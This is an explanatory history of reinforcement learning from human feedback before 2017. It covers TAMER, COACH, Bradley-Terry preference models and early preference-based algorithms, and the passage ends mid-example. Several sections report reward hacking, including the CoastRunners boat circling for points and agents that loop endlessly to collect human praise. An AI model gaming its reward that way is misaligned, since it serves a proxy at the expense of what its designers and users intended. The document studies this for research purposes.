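# Learning from human preferences before and after 2017: academic reinforcement learning research and the origins of RLHF

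## Background: rewards, and three ways people can replace them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. It suits tasks whose goal is hard to write as a formula. The chatbots ChatGPT and Claude both use it, as Lambert, Gilbert and Zick note in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023). Researchers often cite a 2017 paper by safety researchers at the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind as its starting point. By then, university groups in Texas, France and Germany had been training agents on human judgements for years.

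### The reinforcement learning loop

In reinforcement learning (RL), a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a high total reward. At each step, the agent observes the current state of the environment it acts on and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The reward function is the rule that produces this number, and in ordinary RL it alone defines the task. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. A trajectory is a full sequence of states and actions, and a segment, or clip, is a short piece of a trajectory.

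For example, a robot might move along a corridor of five squares with a charging dock on square 5. The state is the robot's square, and the actions are a step left and a step right. The reward is 1 for the step that reaches the dock and 0 for every other step. From square 2, a robot that walks straight to the dock arrives on its third step, and one that steps left first arrives on its fifth. RL systems usually discount later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.9, so the direct trajectory is worth 0.9² = 0.81 and the detour 0.9⁴, about 0.66. Training shifts the policy towards trajectories with a higher total discounted reward. The first step right earns nothing by itself, so the learning algorithm has to assign it part of the credit for the reward two steps later, which is known as the credit assignment problem.

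In the corridor example, the reward function fits on one line. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), from OpenAI and DeepMind, gives a harder example, a robot that has to scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is far from clear which function of camera images and joint angles would identify a well-scrambled egg. Rewarding only the finished dish would not help much, because the robot would have to produce one by accident before it could learn anything. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards for signs of progress, a practice called reward shaping. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) warns that the agent may then collect rewards for behaviour that usually accompanies success without ever succeeding.

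Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what the designer wanted. The standard example is a boat race that Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The video game CoastRunners awards points for hitting targets along a course but not for completing it. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. Their agent instead found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, catching fire and crashing into other boats, and scored on average 20 percent higher than human players. The learning had worked correctly, because circling was the better policy under the game's scoring. DeepMind (2020) used the same race to explain how rewards along the way can change which behaviour is optimal. Clark and Amodei thought the episode harmless in itself. Their suggested remedies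 included human demonstrations and a little human evaluation of the agent's attempts.

### Demonstrations, evaluative feedback and comparisons

People can replace a hand-written reward in three main ways, and each requires something different from them. A backflip is a convenient test case because OpenAI's researchers taught Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do one and also tried to write the reward themselves.

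The researchers spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). Their formula multiplies the robot's backward rotation speed by a factor that grows with its height and, with smaller weights, with the work of its motors and its backward drift. The robot did flip, but the researchers thought it looked less elegant than one that had learned from human judgements. Its success is somewhat at odds with the paper, in which Christiano and colleagues call it unclear how anyone would hand-engineer a reward for such behaviour. The backflip is better evidence that human judgement saves time and gives a nicer result than that it makes an impossible task possible.

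The most familiar kind of human input is a demonstration, in which a person performs the task and the agent learns from the record. In the simplest version, behavioural cloning, the agent learns to reproduce the demonstrated action in each state. Inverse reinforcement learning, for which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms in 2000, searches for a reward function that would explain the demonstrated behaviour, then trains a policy on that function by ordinary RL. However, many reward functions explain the same behaviour. If the robot in the corridor walks steadily to the right, the reward could be for reaching the dock or for each step to the right. Even a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with what it does, since then no policy beats any other. Kaufmann and colleagues add that the method struggles to outperform the demonstrator, and that people often do not demonstrate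 what they would want a machine to do. The backflip would be hard to demonstrate at all, because someone would have to steer three motors, moment by moment, through a somersault on one leg.

Evaluative feedback requires less of a person, who watches the agent and expresses approval or disapproval of what it has just done, as a number or a button press. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) stress in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* that the trainer need not be an expert at the task and only has to judge the agent's behaviour accurately. With Hopper, the trainer would have to praise a good take-off and punish a fall quickly enough that the signal still refers to the right movement, and would have to keep a steady standard. A trainer who rewards a clumsy half-turn in the first ten minutes and scolds the same half-turn an hour later gives contradictory feedback,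 unless the learning algorithm allows for a rising standard.

With comparisons, a person watches two behaviours and picks the better one, without scoring either. For the backflip, the researchers watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and chose the clip that came closer to a flip, giving about 900 answers in less than an hour. OpenAI described the backflip as "simple to judge but challenging to specify", and comparisons suit such tasks because they only require people to judge. People also don't have to keep a scoring scale consistent from one day to the next. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially in simulated robotics. However, the researchers trained the backflip on their own answers, so the result does not show how well lay judges would have done.

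Comparisons have drawbacks too. Each answer carries little information because it doesn't show how much better the preferred clip was or which moment decided the choice. Kaufmann and colleagues cite evidence that a system learning from so little information may reward an irrelevant feature that happened to appear in the preferred clips. Two behaviours can also be hard to compare if they began in very different situations. A judge who understands the task poorly will give poor answers in any format.

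Every kind of live judgement takes human time, and modern RL systems may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, too much for anyone to judge in full. During that hour of backflip comparisons, the simulation ran much faster than real time and produced about 70 hours of experience. Researchers can instead fit a reward model, a function that predicts how good any behaviour is, to a limited number of human judgements, and then train the agent on its predictions. They can fit the model directly to approval scores, which are already numbers, but comparisons need one more step.

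### How comparisons become scores

An RL agent needs a numerical reward, but a comparison only shows which of two items a judge prefers. Researchers usually convert comparisons into numbers with the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assigns every item a positive number, its strength. The probability that a judge prefers item A to item B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If A has strength 3 and B has strength 1, the judge should choose A three times in four.

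Chess ratings follow the same logic. A player's rating is calculated from wins and losses rather than from a direct measure of skill. In the Elo system, the predicted odds depend only on the difference between two players' ratings. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one, and a lead of 200 points to odds of about three to one. The model allows for upsets, which provide much of the information about how far apart two players are. If one player beat another in every game, the results would show who was stronger but not by how much. For the same reason, an item that has never lost a comparison has no finite best-fitting strength.

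A statistician estimates the strengths by finding the set of numbers that makes the recorded choices most probable. *Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) works through a taste test of four versions of one product, with 372 judgements. Tasters preferred version 2 to version 1 in 112 of 140 trials; the fitted model predicts 116. Tasters never compared versions 3 and 4 directly, but their fitted strengths are 0.23 and 0.14, so the model predicts that tasters would choose version 3 about 62 percent of the time. This prediction is possible because both had been compared with versions 1 and 2.

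This works only if odds multiply along a chain. If people prefer A to B by two to one and B to C by three to one, they must prefer A to C by six to one. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, show that this condition is enough to derive the whole model. Real preferences may not meet the condition, though Bradley reports that in his experience with food and consumer testing the model usually fitted well.

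Pooling different judges is a more serious problem, as a small example in the 1952 paper shows. Two tasters compared roast pork from pigs on three diets, five times for each pair of diets. One taster chose the pork from the first diet in one of ten comparisons, the other in seven of ten. The tasters clearly disagreed, but their combined results showed almost no difference between the diets because their opinions largely cancelled out. In *The Nature of Preferences*, Lambert raises a related objection to reward models, which is that they reduce preferences to one number even though people's preferences differ and drift over time. RL inherited its mathematics from control engineering, where the goal is usually definite, such as using the least energy.

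The mathematician Ernst Zermelo proposed the Bradley-Terry model in 1928, before it had that name. He wanted to rate chess players in tournaments where not everyone had played everyone else, and he tried the model on the New York tournament of 1924. Glickman, in *Introductory note to 1928*, finds the same probability formula and almost the same numerical procedure in work from the 1950s. The researchers who did that later work did not cite Zermelo and may not have known of his paper. Bradley came to the problem through work on taste and smell, where, as he put it, "no natural measuring scale is available". American chess officials introduced Elo's ratings in the early 1960s, and the World Chess Federation followed about a decade later. Hamilton and colleagues record that researchers have since applied the model to journal citations, wine tasting, animal behaviour and language models. This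 part of RLHF therefore originated in neither academic RL nor AI safety. Christiano and colleagues credit the model to Bradley and Terry and explain it with Elo's chess ratings.

### The research groups

In 2009, W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone at the University of Texas at Austin presented TAMER, a system that learns from evaluative feedback. It learns to predict a trainer's approval and picks the action it predicts the trainer will approve of most.

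In France, Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag worked with comparisons. They published a first method in 2011, and by 2012 had added a way for the agent to choose which comparisons to ask for.

In Germany, Weiwei Cheng, Johannes Fürnkranz, Eyke Hüllermeier and Sang-Hyeun Park had the same idea in the same year. The field became known as preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL), and Christian Wirth and Fürnkranz wrote a first survey of it in 2013. In a later survey, Kaufmann and colleagues credit the French and German groups with introducing PbRL independently. Hüllermeier co-wrote that later survey and so has a stake in the claim, but the two publications from 2011 support it.

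The fourth group was a collaboration between the safety teams of OpenAI and DeepMind. It included Paul Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei from OpenAI, and Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg from DeepMind. In *Learning through human feedback*, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) present the method as the first result of joint research on technical AI safety, and warn that getting a goal even slightly wrong could lead to dangerous behaviour. This makes the work safety-motivated research, meaning research that its authors justify by the risk that capable AI systems will pursue goals people did not intend. The group also said it wanted to extend RL to tasks that lack a clear reward function, and its paper lists work by all three academic groups among its predecessors.

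The name RLHF came later still, in papers of 2021 and 2022, and its meaning has never quite settled. In the narrower sense, it means RL on a reward model fitted to human judgements, usually comparisons. Kaufmann and colleagues favour a wider sense that includes any method in which human feedback defines the agent's objective, although their survey concentrates on reward models. Where the history of RLHF begins, and whose history it is, depends partly on the definition. What did the safety purpose add to existing research, and is it right to call RLHF a product of safety research?

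## Human approval as a training signal: TAMER and related systems

### Approval used as ordinary reward

The most direct way to use evaluative feedback is to treat it as the reward. A person presses a button, and an ordinary RL algorithm handles the press like a numerical reward from the environment. In 2000 a chat program called Cobot began to learn this way in LambdaMOO, a text-based online community whose members typed both conversation and gestures. Every few minutes Cobot picked one of nine actions, such as introducing two users to each other, raising a topic from the newspaper, starting a word game or staying silent. Anyone could type a command to reward or punish it, and a hug or a spank counted as a weaker signal. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues explain in *Cobot* that the program learned a separate policy for each user and mixed the policies of whoever was in the room, partly so that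 a few enthusiasts could not dominate its behavior.

Over five months, 254 users rewarded or punished Cobot 3,171 times, roughly once for every twenty actions it took. Most users soon lost interest, with 218 giving feedback 20 times or fewer, and for the great majority Cobot's learned policy stayed close to random. One person, called User M in the study, gave feedback 594 times, and Cobot learned almost perfectly that M liked a word game called the roll call. Yet the average reward fell over the five months, which in most RL experiments would mean that the learning had failed. Isbell and colleagues offer two explanations: users grew bored with things they had once enjoyed, and users whose wishes Cobot had learned saw no need to keep rewarding it. User M, for example, gave feedback less often as Cobot's behaviour came to match M's taste. An algorithm that counts missing feedback as a reward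 of zero will therefore underestimate how much a satisfied trainer likes its behaviour.

At the MIT Media Lab, Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal studied how people teach by building a computer game, Sophie's Kitchen, in which people trained a simulated robot through reward and punishment. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) used a simulated robot to examine the assumption behind systems like Cobot that rewards from a person are compatible with the rewards an RL algorithm is designed for. A companion paper with the same title (Thomaz and Breazeal, 2006) reports that people also used the reward signal to steer what the robot would do next. An RL algorithm credits a reward to actions the agent has already taken, so it would reinforce the wrong actions. The researchers then gave teachers a way to offer guidance, and in a second user study the robot's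 learning improved significantly on several measures. Some teachers also gave rewards as encouragement. Adding a separate button for encouragement reduced that habit and brought the remaining feedback closer to what the algorithm was designed for.

In 2011, Patrick Pilarski, Richard Sutton and colleagues used human reward to train the controller of a prosthetic arm that responds to electrical signals from the user's muscles. The wearer of such an arm can tell whether it moves well but usually cannot program a reward function for it.

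### How TAMER learns

Knox and Stone had several reasons for wanting agents to learn from people. In *TAMER* (2008), they point out that long trial and error wears out a physical robot and that bad decisions during learning can cost a lot of money. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009), they give the example of a self-driving car, which should not learn to drive by hitting barriers and endangering pedestrians. They also wanted people who cannot program to be able to teach an agent the behaviour they personally prefer. The 2008 paper adds that some rewards are hard to write down, for instance when a car has to stay on the road, avoid obstacles and keep up its speed all at once. OpenAI and DeepMind gave much the same reason in 2017. The harms Knox and Stone mention are accidents and expense during training, and they did not connect the difficulty of writing down rewards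 with any danger from highly capable AI.

TAMER stands for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. At each time step, the agent adds up any feedback the trainer has given into one number, h. In the Tetris experiments, trainers pressed one key for approval and another for disapproval, and could press several times for emphasis. The agent uses this feedback to learn a function Ĥ(s,a), which predicts how much the trainer would approve of action a in state s. Cobot and the kitchen robot had no such model and passed each person's feedback directly to an RL algorithm.

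If h is zero, the agent leaves the model unchanged, since a silent trainer may be distracted or may have left satisfied. It then takes the action with the highest predicted approval. Most RL agents sometimes try a random action in case it turns out better, but Knox and Stone found that TAMER could usually do without this. Disapproval lowers the predicted approval of a bad action until another action has a higher prediction, and the agent tries that one next. The trainer therefore directs the exploration, which works less well if the trainer does not know about some good actions.

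In Tetris, a player stacks falling pieces and clears each row that fills up completely. TAMER describes a placement by the changes it makes to 22 features of the board, such as the height of the tallest column and the number of holes, which are empty cells with a block somewhere above them. (A later version, Deep TAMER, used a deep neural network instead of hand-picked features.) Predicted approval is a weighted sum of these changes. After each piece of feedback, the agent adjusts the weight w of every feature f as follows:

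w ← w + α × (h − Ĥ) × f

Here f is the change in the feature, and α is the step size, which controls how far a single piece of feedback can move the weights.

Suppose there are only two features and α is 0.1. The current weights are −0.5 for holes and +0.1 for the tallest column, so the agent has a slight and mistaken preference for tall stacks. It places a piece that adds two holes and raises the tallest column by one row. The model predicts an approval of (−0.5 × 2) + (0.1 × 1) = −0.9. The trainer presses the disapproval key twice, so h is −2 and the error is −2 − (−0.9) = −1.1. The weight for holes becomes −0.5 + 0.1 × (−1.1) × 2 = −0.72, and the weight for height becomes 0.1 + 0.1 × (−1.1) × 1 = −0.01.

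This update also changes the predicted approval of placements the trainer has never seen. Before it, the agent would have chosen a move that raised the tallest column by two rows (predicted approval 0.2) over one that changed neither feature (0). After it, the first move scores −0.02, so the agent chooses the second. The feedback doesn't show whether the trainer objected to the holes or the height, so the update lowers both weights, and only further feedback can distinguish the two possibilities. Knox and Stone used much smaller steps, so the predictions might never reach the trainer's actual numbers, but the agent still chooses correctly as long as Ĥ ranks the available actions in the same order as the trainer would.

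Tetris pieces fall slowly enough for a trainer to judge each placement separately. In faster tasks, several actions may go by before a person reacts, so TAMER divides the credit for feedback among recent time steps. Each step's share is the probability that the trainer was responding to it, calculated from a distribution of human reaction times. In one experiment the agent acted about every 0.15 seconds, and Knox and Stone assumed that feedback arrived between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds after its target, with every delay in that range equally likely. If a key press comes exactly at the end of a step, that step gets no credit because it is too recent for the trainer to have reacted to it. The step before it gets 25 percent, and the two before that get 37.5 percent each. The agent averages the features of these steps, weighted by their shares, and applies the update rule to the result.

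### The Tetris and Mountain Car experiments

Nine people trained Tetris agents; five knew AI well and four had no background in computer science. In the instructions they published alongside the 2009 paper, Knox and Stone estimated about ten minutes of practice and fifteen minutes of training, and offered the best trainer a choice of Russian vodka or a good dinner. Trainers did not know which features the agent used or how it learned. By the third game, the agents cleared an average of about 66 lines. Most trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they thought they could not improve the agent further.

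Knox and Stone compared this with published results for autonomous learners, which learn from the game's own score.

| Learner | Lines cleared in game 3 | Peak lines per game | Games to reach the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational RL | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Cross-entropy method with RL | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

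TAMER learned far faster than anything else in the table, but the best autonomous learners eventually cleared thousands of times as many lines. Knox and Stone suspected that TAMER's small, constant-sized updates caused its low peak, since some of the stronger learners used the same kind of weighted sum. They also thought that a weighted sum might be enough to describe a strong way of playing but too simple for a person's approval. The trainers may therefore not have been the main obstacle. The speed comparison counts games and leaves out what the trainers already knew about Tetris. That is fair if the main goal is to limit failed games, but less so if it is to save human time.

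The other task in the 2009 paper was Mountain Car, in which a simulated car must rock back and forth between two hills until it has enough momentum to climb one of them. Nineteen people each trained three agents for up to twenty attempts per agent. They were told to drive the car themselves first, until they had a clear idea of the fastest route. The TAMER agents were compared with two versions of Sarsa, a standard RL algorithm, one tuned to do well over three attempts and the other over twenty. On average, the TAMER agents did better than the three-attempt version throughout. They beat the twenty-attempt version for the first five attempts, after which the two were about level. Agents with the five best trainers beat both versions, while agents with the five worst did somewhat worse than the twenty-attempt version.

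The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen, which supports the claim that lay people can teach these agents, though four is a very small sample. Knox and Stone concluded that human training produces a good policy quickly, but that a well-tuned autonomous learner eventually reaches a better one. They proposed combining the two, using human feedback to guide early learning and the environment's reward to fine-tune the policy.

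### Why TAMER ignores future reward

TAMER has a discount factor of 0, so the agent considers only the approval it expects for its next action. Knox and Stone reason that the trainer has already looked ahead. In the corridor from the background section, someone who sees the robot take its first step towards the dock can praise it immediately because they know where the step leads. The praise reflects the step's long-term value, so the agent doesn't have to estimate that value by adding up later rewards. It only has to assign credit to actions from the second or so before each key press. The rest is supervised learning, which means fitting a function to labelled examples.

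Unlike most later RLHF, TAMER uses its learned model of human approval to choose actions directly. Christiano and colleagues also fitted a model to human judgements nine years later, in 2017, but they used its predictions as the reward for an RL algorithm that maximises total reward over time. Knox and Stone wrote in 2008 that TAMER should not count as an RL algorithm in the textbook sense, so it belongs to RLHF only in the wider sense of the term.

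In *Teaching Agents with Human Feedback*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) compare the shortsighted approach to the way pets and young children choose between options, and admit that the trainer has to micromanage the agent. A farsighted agent could learn the goal and find its own way there. However, when Knox and Stone (2012) reviewed earlier systems in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, they found that all of them had discounted future reward unusually heavily. Cobot's discount factor was 0.7 and the kitchen robot's was 0.75. The prosthesis controller's was 0.99, but its time steps lasted only five milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for about 13 percent of its value.

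They suspected that excessive praise was the reason. In the first quarter of Thomaz and Breazeal's training sessions, when the robot usually performed worst, 16 of 18 people gave more rewards than punishments. In two TAMER experiments, 45 of 46 trainers gave more positive than negative feedback in total, and the remaining trainer gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines a game gave mostly praise.

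Suppose the trainer of the corridor robot gives 1 point for each step towards the dock and takes away half a point for each step back. The session ends when the robot docks. A shortsighted robot always steps towards the dock and soon arrives. With a discount factor of 0.99, walking straight from square 2 to the dock is worth about 3 points, but pacing back and forth forever is worth about 25, so a farsighted robot that learned these rewards correctly would never dock. Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem. It is a form of reward hacking, like the boat that circled a lagoon in CoastRunners, but the faulty reward comes from the trainer instead of a game designer.

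To test the idea, Knox and Stone took models of approval learned from 19 people training Mountain Car agents, and used them to train new RL agents with different discount factors. With a factor of 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and with 0.99, 18 of them did. The agents collected more predicted approval as their driving got worse. But the 19 people had been training shortsighted agents, and might have trained farsighted ones differently. Knox and Stone therefore asked 42 online participants to train a robot in a small maze, each with one of five discount factors set from the start. Success still fell steadily as the factor rose. In 35 of the 42 resulting models, the robot could gain approval each time it went around a loop.

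In *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, Knox and Stone (2013) remedied the problem in the maze by moving the robot back to the start when it reached the goal and letting the learning continue, so that reaching the goal no longer ended the praise. Participants could then train farsighted agents about as well as shortsighted ones, and Knox and Stone knew of no earlier system that had consistently learned in this farsighted way from live human reward. The farsighted agents also learned more about the task. Of the 19 successfully trained agents with a discount factor of 0.99, 18 found the goal from each of ten squares off the usual route. When the researchers blocked that route, 9 of the 19 still reached the goal, while no agent with a discount factor below 0.9 did. Knox and Stone point out that some of the farsighted agents may simply have visited more of the maze during training.

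The remedy worked less well with algorithms that could handle larger tasks. The maze had only 30 squares, so the algorithm could recalculate the value of every square about 40 times per step. In a bigger environment, an algorithm has to concentrate on states near the agent. With such an algorithm, the median time to first reach the goal rose from 70 steps to 250. Because most feedback was positive, squares the algorithm had updated often looked better than squares it had barely considered, and the agent tended to stay in familiar squares.

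A last experiment added a pit that sent the robot back to the start. In the version where an episode ended at the goal or the pit, the algorithm that was worse at maximising predicted approval did better at the task. Knox and Stone commented that "failing to achieve an undesirable objective can be better than achieving it". They came across this effect while studying how people teach a robot to find water in a maze, and concern about powerful optimisation of a flawed objective later became central to AI safety.

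### Feedback that depends on what the agent already does

TAMER treats a trainer's feedback as a grade for an action. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) argue that people grade an action against what they have come to expect from the agent. They asked online participants to train a virtual dog to walk quickly to a goal without crossing certain squares. The dog's behaviour was preprogrammed. For two rounds it behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the group, and in the third it always took the same passable route, which avoided the forbidden squares but was longer than necessary. Participants rated each step from −50 to 50. The first step of the third round received an average rating of +9.8 from people who had watched a bad dog and so saw an improvement, −18.3 from those who had watched a passable one and −10.8 from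 those who had watched a good one.

RL researchers call this kind of relative judgement the advantage of an action, which is the action's long-term value minus the average value of what the agent would do under its current policy. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3. If the agent nearly always takes the worst, the middle action has an advantage of about +1, but once the agent has learned to take the best, that advantage falls to about −1. The best action's advantage shrinks to zero as it becomes routine. A trainer who gives feedback in this way would gradually stop praising good behaviour, as Cobot's users did.

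MacGlashan and colleagues based COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) on this idea. In actor-critic RL methods, an actor chooses actions and a critic estimates how much better or worse each one turned out than expected. COACH replaces the critic's estimate with the human's feedback. Positive feedback makes recent actions more likely and negative feedback makes them less likely, without any model of the trainer's approval.

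The researchers compared COACH with TAMER on a small wheeled robot that had to react to a ball and a cylinder. COACH learned all five of the behaviours they tried, each in under two minutes, while TAMER learned three and tended to forget earlier lessons. In one demonstration, the trainer taught the TAMER robot to stay still by giving many quick rewards that added up to a large total. When the trainer later rewarded it once for staying still, the robot drove off. TAMER treated the single reward as a new, lower rating for staying still, so the reward it predicted for staying still fell below the reward it predicted for moving forward. With COACH, any reward makes the rewarded action more likely. The trainer was one of the researchers, who knew how COACH worked and used teaching strategies that suit it, so the results are better evidence of what a skilled user can do than of what a lay person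 would achieve.

The disagreement is also narrower than it first appears, because Knox and Stone expected trainers to raise their standards as the agent improved and designed TAMER to keep updating its model for that reason. They treated changing standards as drift the model has to follow, whereas MacGlashan and colleagues treated them as information about the agent's progress. In *Policy Shaping* (2013), Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues had instead treated feedback as evidence about which action is correct, and they reported that their method coped well with rare and inconsistent feedback.

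COACH's mathematical guarantee assumes that the trainer's feedback follows the advantage function or the underlying action values. Both depend on the agent's policy, which a person can only guess by watching the agent. The allowance for the trainer's reaction time also needs adjusting. MacGlashan and colleagues used 0.2 seconds, while *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which extended COACH, found that just over a second worked for its trainers and task. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), Shah, Halpern and colleagues, including original COACH co-author Michael Littman, showed that COACH can learn sub-optimal behaviour even from advantage-based feedback, and also when people give feedback as ordinary reward or as a verdict on the policy. They proposed a modified version and proved that it converges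 for all three kinds of feedback.

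## Comparisons instead of scores: the first preference-based algorithms

TAMER and COACH both depend on how trainers use a scale, but trainers praise too much and change their standards as the agent improves. Comparisons remove the need for a scale. The French and German groups presented their first algorithms at the same machine learning conference in Athens in 2011. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag had a judge rank a robot's whole behaviours. In *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues used preferences between single actions.

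### Why the two groups gave up numerical rewards

The French group worked on swarm robotics, in which many small, cheap robots carry out a task together. The goal is set for the whole swarm, so it is unclear what reward each robot should get. An engineer can't easily demonstrate the right behaviour either, because nobody knows in advance what each robot should do to produce the collective result. Akrour and colleagues compare the problem to designing an ant so that the colony gets its work done. Simulators were not much help, since cheap robots differ from one another and the computation needed to simulate a swarm grows faster than the number of robots. The group could still rely on a person to watch two behaviours and tell which was closer to the goal, even if that person didn't know how to reach it.

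The German group of Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues objected to numerical rewards. *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the 2012 journal version of their work, takes its main example from medicine. Earlier researchers had used RL to plan chemotherapy and had given the death of a patient a reward of −60. Their reward function needed four thresholds and eight scores in all, and those researchers had noticed that these choices strongly influenced the results. Football has a milder form of the same problem, because a corner is better than a throw-in and worse than a goal, but nobody can say by how much.

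People also often make judgements without numbers. Chess commentators mark moves with symbols that run from "??" for a blunder to "!!" for an excellent move, and mark positions as better for White or Black. These symbols rank positions without giving the chance of winning from any of them. Fürnkranz and colleagues point out that chess programs trained by RL had learned only from self-play, without using these annotations.

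### Ranking whole behaviours

In the 2011 French algorithm, the robot's policy is a small neural network that turns sensor readings into motor commands. The robot runs a policy in front of the judge, who ranks the new behaviour against all the earlier ones. The algorithm uses this ranking to fit a function that estimates the value of any behaviour. It then searches for a policy that scores well on this function, and the robot demonstrates that policy next.

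The value function needs a description of each behaviour. The network's weights would make a poor one, because a tiny change in a weight can make the robot turn left instead of right at an obstacle and alter everything that follows. Akrour and colleagues instead grouped similar sensor and motor readings into clusters, called sensorimotor states, and recorded the fraction of its time that the robot spent in each. The estimated value of a behaviour is a weighted sum of these fractions. To find the weights w, the algorithm minimises

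½‖w‖² + C × (sum of the shortfalls)

A shortfall occurs when a preferred behaviour scores less than one point above the behaviour it beat. The first term keeps the weights small, and the constant C sets how heavily shortfalls count.

Suppose a robot is looking for a charging dock with a light on it. Its readings fall into three clusters: a wall close by, open floor, and the light in view. C is 1. The robot has already demonstrated behaviours A and B, and the judge preferred B.

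| Behaviour | Wall | Open floor | Light | Value before the round | Value after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: stays by the wall | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.36 | −0.60 |
| B: wanders about | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| C: circles on open floor | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| D: drives towards the light | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

With this single comparison, the best weights are B's fractions minus A's: −0.6 for the wall, +0.6 for open floor and 0 for the light, which the robot has not yet seen. The robot then tries random variations of its policy without the judge and finds behaviours C and D. C has the higher estimated value only because the light's weight is still 0.

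The algorithm therefore adds a bonus for behaviours that differ from all the earlier ones. To compare two behaviours, it counts the states that only one of them visits, subtracts the number that both visit, and divides the result by the square root of the product of the numbers of states each visits. D shares open floor with A and B but visits the light instead of the wall, so its bonus is (2 − 1)/√(2 × 2) = 0.5. The bonus for C is (1 − 1)/√(1 × 2) = 0. If the bonus has a weight of 1, D's total is 0.74 and C's is 0.60, so the robot demonstrates D.

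The judge ranks D above B and A. Refitting the weights gives −0.8 for the wall, 0.2 for open floor and 0.6 for the light. Circling on open floor now scores less than driving towards the light, so the next search will favour policies that keep the light in view. In the full algorithm, the weight of the bonus also rises after a successful demonstration and falls after a failed one.

Akrour and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot with eight infrared sensors that had to cross a maze. A computer program acted as the judge, ranking higher whichever behaviour reached the target sooner or came closer to it. On average the robot reached the target after 39 demonstrations, compared with 140 for an evolutionary search that used the judge's rankings directly, without a value function. The method needed fewer demonstrations because the robot tried 70 variations of its policy before each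 one and discarded the unpromising ones without showing them to the judge. In a second task, in which two robots had to explore an arena together, the method was about ten times as fast as the direct search. When the researchers fitted the value function to the network's weights instead of the sensorimotor states, the advantage in the maze disappeared.

The figure of 39 understates the judge's work, because placing a new behaviour in a ranking of 38 can take up to six comparisons. The group wanted a method that works without a simulator, but ran all its experiments in simulation so that others could reproduce them.

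The paper describes the learned value function as an embedded "system of values" that the robot could compute on board. The group had a practical purpose in mind, although the phrase sounds like the later vocabulary of AI safety. The robot could use the function to adjust its policy as its motors wore out.

### Preferences between actions

The German algorithm learns which action to prefer in each state by using roll-outs, which are simulated trial runs. To compare two actions, it runs several simulations of each from the same state, taking the action first and then following the current policy to the end. It then checks which action led to better trajectories.

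The algorithm uses these preferences to train a label ranker, which ranks the available actions in any given state. Fürnkranz and colleagues built theirs from one classifier for each pair of actions. With four actions there are six pairs, so six classifiers vote, and the action with the most votes ranks first. The new policy always takes the top-ranked action. The algorithm then runs new roll-outs with that policy, trains a new ranker, and repeats these steps until the policy stops improving. This loop is known as policy iteration.

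An older version of policy iteration trained on a state only if one action was clearly better than all the rest, which seldom happens when there are many similar actions. Fürnkranz and colleagues compared it with a preference-based version on two tasks, Mountain Car and balancing a pole on a cart. When the cart had three possible actions, the older method could use 59 percent of the sampled states and the preference-based method 74 percent. With nine actions, the figures were 27 and 78 percent. The preference-based method also kept its success rate as the number of actions grew, while the older method's fell. In both tasks, the program computed the preferences from ordinary numerical rewards, so the gain came from using the same information more fully. The results are therefore little evidence of whether people's comparisons would be good enough.

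The chemotherapy study came closer to the group's original reason for using preferences. Simulated patients received one of four doses each month for six months. A higher dose shrinks the tumour but is more toxic, and both a large tumour and high toxicity raise the risk of death. Fürnkranz and colleagues ranked outcomes without weighing tumour size against toxicity. They ranked survival above death and treated two deaths as incomparable. If the patient survived under both treatments, one treatment was better only if it did at least as well on both final tumour size and peak toxicity. Otherwise, the two outcomes were incomparable.

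Incomparable outcomes make it harder to say which policy is better, because each policy leads to many outcomes with different probabilities. The group considers one policy better than another if, for every outcome, it is at least as likely to reach that outcome or something better. Suppose there are four outcomes: death, survival with a large tumour, survival with high toxicity, and survival with neither. One treatment leads to them with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, and another with 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1.

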